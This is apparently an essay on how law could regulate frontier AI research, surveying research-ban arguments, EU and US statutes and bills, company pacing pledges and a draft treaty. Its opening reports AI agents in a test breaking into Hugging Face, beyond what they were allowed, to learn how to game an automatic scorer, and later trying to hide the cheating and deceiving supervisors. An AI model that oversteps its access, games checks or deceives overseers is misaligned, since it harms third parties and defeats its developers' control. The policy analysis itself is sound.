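The tests measured how well the agents could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with one another. METR (2026), which investigated with the research group Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish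 reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

By then the agents could already produce correct answers without solving the problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could make it accept those answers as genuine. OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent found its answer, so the attack could not have raised their scores. At least one agent reasoned beforehand that the action was arguably unauthorized.

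Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents were responsible.

Rules that apply only once a model has customers will miss harm of this kind. A safety test before sale would not have helped, because the model that led the attack was "an internal-only research prototype" (OpenAI, 2026). The threat of liability would also have done little during the week when the company did not know what its agents were doing.

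The incident is much weaker evidence for a ban on research. The agents were not designing better AI, and the attackers got only limited private data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its safeguards, and its monitoring was poor. A law requiring strict isolation and monitoring of such tests might have prevented the attack while letting the research continue. The test was also meant to show which safeguards the models would need, so a ban on frontier research that exempted safety testing might have permitted it.

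### Releases that nobody can recall

A company that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies the way a carmaker can recall a faulty car. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, "a recall may be beside the point" once a singularity has arrived.

Suppose a release has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 30 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, so releasing is better than never releasing. If a year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, and the delay would reduce the good by 1 unit, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. But if the company could recall the release after only 1 unit of harm, releasing immediately would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8, and waiting would be a mistake. The case for waiting therefore depends on the release being irreversible and on testing revealing something useful.

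There may not be much time to test. OpenAI expects models with published weights to soon match the abilities of its July agents, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that such models are four months behind the best closed ones.

The permanence of published weights also has advantages. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyze the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from DeepLearning.AI, the team then turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on its own machines. No company could withdraw that model or block its use. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that AI safety requires openness and broad access for defenders. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had backed a public letter in favor of open weights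 that same month, and even Anthropic, which did not sign it, said it had never advocated a ban (Willison, 2026).

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, which supports a check before publication, and a government could require that check without restricting research. The argument is stronger for methods, because a research paper or an employee who leaves for a rival can spread a dangerous technique before anyone has built a product with it.

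### The Yudkowsky and Soares case for a research ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to outlaw research into more powerful and efficient AI algorithms. In *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their main example is a single 2017 paper that described the algorithm behind today's language models and made it practical to train useful AI on specialised commercial chips. Another such advance might make it possible to train dangerous AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Measures to prevent superintelligence would then have to become far more intrusive, and would fail sooner.

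The argument is aimed at people who hope to control chips without restricting research. Suppose that training a dangerous system takes 100,000 specialised chips today, and that better methods halve the number every year (a rate chosen only for illustration). After ten years it would take about 98 chips. Inspectors who once had to watch a few large data centres would have to watch thousands of small ones, and any legal limit on compute would also have to halve every year. A ban on research into better methods would slow the fall in the number of chips needed.

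Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no law can stop people thinking about algorithms in private. They guess that banning publication would deter 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. If 200,000 people could do the work, 200 would remain undeterred. Without salaries, large computers or open discussion, those 200 would probably progress slowly, though one good idea might be enough.

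"Attention Is All You Need," the 2017 paper written mostly by researchers at Google, presented its algorithm as a better way to translate between languages, so McGinnis's doubts about spotting dangerous research apply here too. To catch the next such paper, a ban would have to cover nearly all work on making AI better or cheaper, including work that only improves translation or saves electricity. In the United States, it would also face the constitutional protection for publishing that *Bernstein* illustrates.

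Like Kurzweil, Chesterman (2026) worries in *From Slaves to Synths?* that prohibition might drive the work underground, but he takes some encouragement from the existing bans on human cloning and on biological and chemical weapons. Biological weapons are a doubtful example, because the Soviet Union secretly continued its weapons programme after joining the ban.

Training may also never become efficient enough for consumer hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it could, but some minimum amount of compute may be unavoidable. They accept the drawbacks of a ban because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Someone who thinks catastrophe is merely possible could agree with their point about algorithms and still prefer a narrower rule.

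### Acting without reliable odds

How far regulation should go therefore depends on a risk that nobody can measure. The law professor Matthew Tokson argues for acting anyway. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of a law is a loss of 10 units and the worst result of having no law is a loss of 1,000, lawmakers following maximin would pass the law.

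Maximin gives the same answer whether the chance of the larger loss is one in two or one in a billion, so critics can fairly object that it would justify almost anything, even opposite policies. A law that delayed advanced AI also has a terrible worst case, because that AI might one day have stopped a pandemic that kills billions. The newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, Tokson's main target, argued that governments should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that human extinction by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its probability.

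Tokson avoids the first problem by applying maximin only to risks that are more than trivial, but this again requires estimating probability. He thinks people can do so roughly by multiplying three chances: that someone builds AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that the conflict leads to extinction. This doesn't narrow the probability much. If each chance could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the product could be anywhere from 0.1 to 73 percent.

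Surveys are not much more reliable. Tokson writes that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 percent or more. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical answer was 5 percent for AI in general and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of it. A narrower danger can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference suggests that the wording affected the answers.

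Still, a legislator doesn't need an exact figure. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worthwhile if it removed more than a 1 in 13,000 chance of extinction. If the total risk is 5 percent and the delay removes a hundredth of it, the reduction is 1 in 2,000 and the delay is worthwhile. If the total risk is 0.1 percent, removing a hundredth of it is a reduction of only 1 in 100,000, and the delay isn't worthwhile. Uncertain risks can therefore justify some sacrifices but not all. The July incident makes low estimates of the second probability, that of conflicting goals, harder to defend, but provides little evidence about the third.

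### Who supports restraint, and what they signed

Two public statements show how support for restraint has grown, but people often confuse what they call for. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably". More than 15,000 people signed on the first day, and some 68,000 had signed by late 2025, among them scientists, politicians and Prince Harry. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause. But the text sets conditions for lifting the ban, and it leaves open who would enforce it and how anyone would judge whether the conditions had been met.

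Employees of AI companies published the second statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. They warn that automated research might speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reprints the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this restraint allowed so many senior people to sign.

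The signatories soon numbered more than 1,300, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. By an early count, about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signatories know more than most outsiders about how quickly AI is taking over research, so their concern is informative, but they volunteered and are not a representative sample of the industry. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was full of "doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws went further, calling on the companies themselves to coordinate.

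The main difference between the two statements is that the prohibition would stop development by default, until people were convinced that it was safe, while the employees' proposal would let it continue until somebody decided that it was too dangerous. The means to slow it would then be ready. Dean Ball, the sceptic of regulation, who now works at OpenAI, signed the employees' letter. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today.

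The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues that nobody at a frontier company should currently be working on capabilities. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. In terms of the earlier games, he thinks the chance of ruin is already so high that a company does better to refrain whatever its rivals do. He adds that each company that stops makes it easier for the rest to stop. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks before.

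Soares considers the employees' letter too soft because it mentions "emerging risks" and security measures where he would speak of the end of civilisation. But a worldwide ban would also need a way to check that every country was obeying it, so people who want a ban have good reason to support work on tools for checking. They disagree with the letter's more moderate supporters about the period before those tools exist, when research would continue. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about algorithms, one more breakthrough in that period could make a later ban almost impossible to enforce.

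## What controls on research exist or have been proposed?

As of early December 2026, no American law clearly forbids a company from setting thousands of copies of a new frontier model to work designing its successor the day after it finishes training, without releasing it to customers. European law probably doesn't forbid this either. An intelligence explosion would begin with a step like this. The laws in force mostly make companies write down how they manage their risks. The proposals go much further, from a wait of a few weeks to a treaty that would have stopped the company from training the model at all.

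Federal policy in the United States is less restrictive than any of these. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a new model, although it includes some national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Companies therefore don't need a licence to experiment with their models either.

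### The European Union's two research exemptions

The EU's AI Act covers AI more broadly than any American statute, but Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. One covers models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a university can rely on it as long as its purpose stays scientific. The other covers research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. This exemption is available until launch even to a company that plans to sell its model.

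Once a general-purpose model is on the European market, the EU's AI Act requires its developer, wherever the company is based, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. These duties have applied since August 2025.

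Whether they would apply on that Tuesday is debatable. According to one of the act's recitals (explanatory passages at the front), a model is not on the market if its developer uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company could argue that designing a successor is purely internal, and the Commission could reply that the company's next product depends on it. Even if the Commission won, the company would not need permission to continue, though it would have to assess and reduce the risks.

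### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for research. It applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they cover a large company's research division but not university laboratories, which are too small.

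The statute also has to address internal use explicitly, because under its definition a company "deploys" a model only by making it available to somebody else. Each large developer must publish a plan explaining how it reviews its precautions before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The plan must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

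SB 53 would let the company go ahead on Tuesday if its own published plan allowed the work. State officials might not read about it until three months later, if at all. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful oversight, or evading control. Very fast self-improvement isn't on that list, so a company would have to include it in its plan only if it saw how self-improvement could lead to one of the listed harms.

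The duty to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception subverts the developer's controls or monitoring, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, so a regulator might have been able to argue that this counted, but with difficulty.

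Companies also write their own plans. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He worries that a company could submit one document for the law while following another in practice, and he doubts that any specification for a risk report could stop a determined company from gaming it.

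New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely resembles SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The version that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The 2025 text exempted accredited universities for their academic research.

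Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An annual audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own plan, but it would not delay an individual experiment.

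### A federal bill that reaches inside companies

The most detailed federal bill of this milder kind is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from Amuse on X that calls for the bill to be redrafted, describes its tiers. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and auditors would check each year that they followed it. "Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation.

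This organisation would have a harder job than an auditor, because it would judge whether the framework, if the company followed it exactly, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including when the company uses the model internally. This addresses the weakness Mowshowitz sees in SB 53, that a company can follow an inadequate plan and still comply. The government could impose emergency restrictions only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws.

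Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers a mandatory government review of the most advanced models because he thinks private audits alone are not enough. Amuse on X worries more about a shortage of assessors. If only three firms qualified and each appointment took nine months, the delays would amount to a ban imposed without a vote.

### Rules that companies have set for themselves

The strictest rule now in operation on companies' internal use of AI models has no legal force. Anthropic announced it on 30 November 2026 in an essay by Dario Amodei, which *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes at length. Under the rule, which Anthropic calls an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using it in any research meant to make later models more capable.

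Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that while Anthropic delays pre-training its next model, it will use a new model for security and safety research, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities work. This matters because some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, have served both purposes. A strict version of the rule would exempt tests of the new model but not work on new training methods, even for safety.

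Anthropic has also postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. WPXI reports that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to strengthen security and alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay doesn't affect smaller research projects. In the preceding months, the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News. It had also begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

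Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. The newsletter also found that the company's October filing for its stock market listing included the delay as a risk to investors. That makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties. It also means the company had already disclosed part of its November announcement.

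OpenAI also paused training and testing of its strongest models in September while it worked on safety and security, and accepted a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Any company can end such a pause whenever it likes, and none of these measures applies to a competitor.

### What Amodei wants Congress to require

Amodei has asked for stronger laws three times in six months. In June 2026 he published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which portrays legislatures as very slow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for several dangers, including automated AI research. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on the industry to slow its work on capabilities. The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal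 law with five elements that would apply to companies developing AI at or near the frontier.

| Element | What the law would require | Stage it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Training, internal use and release |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed outside body, and power to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk | Training, internal use and release |
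| Embedded evaluators | Independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee | Everything inside the company |
| Speed limit | A wait, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones | Internal use for research |
| Pacing | An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without adequate safety and security | Training, internal use and release |

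The fourth element is the most direct control on research. Amodei presents it as a way to separate routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters data, from full recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to allow. The rule avoids the need to classify individual projects. The old model may do any kind of research, but the new one may not do capabilities research until people have had time to study it. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that there would probably be narrow exceptions for alignment, security and safety work.

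A legislature would still have to define "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose the phrase meant scoring at least 10 percent higher than the previous model on an agreed scale. A company could then release five updates, each 5 percent better than the last, and finish with a model 28 percent better (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28) without waiting. The legislature could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that had completed its waiting period.

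Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait restricts only Anthropic, so if the company released a model during that period, a rival could buy access and immediately use it for frontier research. Under Amodei's broader proposal for Congress, a new model "cannot be used" to enhance future frontier models, which could apply to customers and competitors as well as the developer. To enforce that against customers, somebody would have to monitor how they used the model.

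The last element is the most open-ended. Amodei prefers blocking unsafe models to capping compute, and according to Hot Air he would let the agency act even when a model posed no imminent danger. Anthropic had lobbied for a milder rule. Under a draft bill that the company circulated in Congress and Politico published in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. The draft also set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁵ training operations, which Hot Air considers far too low because today's leading models take about 10²⁷. The compute threshold would matter less if the agency could add its own capability thresholds, because compute would then determine which companies the agency watched rather than which models it blocked.

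Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they complied with that law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but is less confident about the embedded evaluators, because companies have intellectual property to protect and, in his view, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

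The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the waiting period and supported the first three elements. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected to pacing by capability thresholds because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over which models are safe. The group would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether safeguards match a model's abilities, though a cap would also limit harmless research. Häggström, a critic of both Anthropic and OpenAI, complained that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will adopt only 14 without a guarantee that competitors will do the same.

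### OpenAI's proposal to limit how smart AI gets

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. The statement, by Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. At the first, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model. The company proposes these limits as shared standards for the industry, and Altman called them a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit.

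Unusually, OpenAI suggests a number for defining the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. If a model gives the pieces of text that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n].

A model that gave one piece a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/32 would score 8, the same as a model that gave both pieces 1/8. A lower score means better prediction. A threshold might therefore bar a company from training a model to score below a set figure until the company has shown that it can monitor the resulting model.

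A company can calculate perplexity during training, before the model does anything dangerous. But scores are comparable only if every company uses the same text and divides it into pieces in the same way. Reinforcement learning and access to tools can also make a model far more capable without improving its predictions, so OpenAI proposes using perplexity together with other tests. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models were better than people at guessing the next word, though those models were not superintelligent.

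### The data centre moratorium

The bills before Congress would do more than any of this, but none is close to becoming law. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which the Senate referred to the Commerce Committee. It would regulate hardware by banning the construction or upgrading of AI data centres until Congress had passed laws that met a long list of conditions and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium. Some conditions concern safety, such as federal approval of AI products before release. Others have little to do with a singularity. For example, the gains from AI would have to benefit workers, and new data centres could not raise electricity bills.

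The bill defines an AI data centre as any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, or any site above 20 megawatts that has very power-dense server racks or liquid cooling, whatever its computers are for. A large new supercomputer for weather forecasting could qualify, and the bill has no exemption for science. The bill would also stop exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws.

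Yet this bill would not immediately constrain the company in the example, which already has its chips. Copies of its AI could keep designing a successor in an existing building throughout the moratorium. The bill would start to constrain the company when the successor needed more compute than the company owned.

### Khanna's ban on self-improvement

Representative Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026) describes the proposal from a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC. He had not yet introduced the bill when the summary appeared in late September 2026.

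The same agency would license the training and deployment of models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would set standards for test environments and kill switches, and auditors inside each laboratory would report to it. Employees who disabled safeguards could face criminal charges. Khanna says he based the bill on talks with safety organisations, including METR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rather than on what AI executives wanted.

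The effect on the company in the example would depend on how the bill defined "recursively self-improve". If the term covered only systems that work without people, the company could assign a few engineers to supervise the copies and continue. If it covered any use of a model to build a better one, as in OpenAI's looser sense, the bill would outlaw much of what the leading companies already do. Either way, the company would already have needed a licence to train the model.

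### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone furthest in Congress. Their bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, where it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, according to The Standard. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence. Both versions were still in committee in early November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, wants Democrats to take up a pause and a ban on the first day of the new Congress.

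Sanders and Casar's definition of superintelligence changed in September. Their one-page summary from early that month included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Sanders's own announcement of the plan had instead referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, described an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

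Two of these changes make the ban narrower. First, the early summary counted fields in which a system matches or exceeds people, while the later definition counts only fields in which it exceeds them. A system that equals people in 60 fields out of 100, beats them in 30 and does worse in 10 would be banned under the early summary but not under the later definition. Second, the new wording drops the reference to systems that somebody could easily modify. It still does not specify which people to compare the AI with. A system might beat the average adult in most fields but lose to the best specialist in every one of them, so a court's verdict could depend on which comparison it chose.

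The second part of the definition does not depend on human performance. A system also counts as superintelligent if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", for instance by overthrowing the federal government. This would cover a narrow system that was brilliant at biology and poor at everything else. Testing for such capabilities safely would be very hard.

Another provision may affect research more than the ban on superintelligence itself. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI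 Superintelligence*. The provision aims to stop development well short of superintelligence, which addresses the complaint that a ban on superintelligence alone would apply too late.

But some of these traits are already common. OpenAI's agents deceived their supervisors in the summer of 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. If the ability to deceive were enough alone to trigger the ban on precursors, the ban could cover many models on sale today, even though Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. The drafters could reduce this problem by setting a threshold for each trait, such as how much a model can help a trained biologist make a weapon.

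The bill would also pause advanced AI development, which it generally defines as work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. Read literally, this would stop a company from retraining a released model to correct a dangerous fault. A president who disliked the law could also prolong the pause by leaving posts in the department empty.

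After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide reports that the department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and some could be banned from the industry for ten years. Under this bill, the company in the example would have committed an offence before Monday by training the model during the pause.

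Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that multiple employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. When Amodei published his five elements, Casar replied on social media that blog posts were nice but laws were better (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)).

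### A treaty that restricts ideas as well as machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted the strictest controls. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

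The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations everywhere. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. These limits are much lower than those in any statute or bill.

| Training compute | Rule that uses it | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Draft treaty | Training needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Training is illegal |
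| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| 10²⁵ | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Development stops until federal rules exist |
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The largest developers must publish safety plans |

A frontier model of 10²⁷ operations would use a thousand times the treaty's upper limit. Some fairly modest models would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or about four times the limit. They chose low limits deliberately because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need.

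The treaty would also prohibit more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, someone with a legal set of 16 could reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

Better methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, so the draft treaty also restricts research. It targets research that advances towards superintelligence, especially better algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second kind would include work on training large models on scattered consumer hardware, because inspectors could no longer find the training by looking for large groups of specialised chips.

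Article VIII sorts this restricted research into controlled and prohibited categories, and exempts work on specific applications. A team improving software that reads medical scans could carry on, while a team looking for a more efficient way to train general-purpose models might not be allowed to. The exemption resembles use-based regulation, since it protects work with a practical purpose. But officials applying Article VIII could have exempted the most important advance of the decade, because the 2017 paper behind today's language models presented its algorithm as a better way to translate.

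Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up valuable AI capabilities and the American lead, might expose secrets during inspections, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement. Their draft includes a version that starts from present conditions and adds restrictions in stages.

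## Can regulation reach frontier research at all?

A rule on research is of little use unless somebody can tell when a company breaks it. Legal scholars writing before giant data centres thought violations would be very hard to detect, partly because AI research needed so little equipment. Frontier research now needs a lot of equipment, but some of their other reasons still hold.

### From the garage to the gigawatt

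McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, supported his claim about garages by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires a few known technologies, large facilities and more money than most groups other than governments have, whereas AI could be developed in many possible ways, on a budget a college could afford. He concluded that nobody could verify a treaty against such research, and that even a domestic ban would be hard to enforce because the work was easy and could be very lucrative. He also rejected Bill Joy's suggestion that scientists swear an oath, as doctors do, not to pursue AI that might displace humanity. Many would refuse, and the rest would struggle to keep it because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

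Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* names four features that make AI development hard to regulate in advance. Development can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, and diffuse, because people working on one component may live far apart. It can also be discrete, meaning that separate groups make the parts at different times without coordinating, and opaque, because developers can hide how a system works. His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. On a single day in April 2015, nine people from at least four countries made 19 changes to it. A law in any one of those countries would have had little effect on the project.

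But Scherer also thought that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and big corporations might be the only builders of advanced AI for many years. Computing power did turn out to be crucial. According to *Colossus 2* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the Memphis data centre of that name cost about $35.8 billion and has the computing power of 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists an even larger site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 megawatts used by the city of San Diego.

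Few organisations can pay for such sites. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A regulator trying to locate most AI chips could start by asking these five companies.

Work outside the leading laboratories still matters, however. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of computing power lies outside them, so a regulator who watched only those laboratories would miss it. Somebody with a few chips can still test an idea, even if turning it into a frontier model takes a data centre.

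### What an inspector can see

Epoch AI finds large data centres through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the cooling equipment visible outside. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A government could do better by sending inspectors or demanding electricity bills.

Smaller sites, those using less than 100 megawatts, are harder to find, according to Epoch AI. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power, 100 megawatts would run the equivalent of about 118,000 H100s. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the site could train a model with 10²⁷ operations, the amount used for today's leading models, in a little over three months. Outside researchers could therefore overlook a site capable of frontier work.

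Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what it is used for. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and an inspector could not tell these uses apart by reading the electricity meter. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

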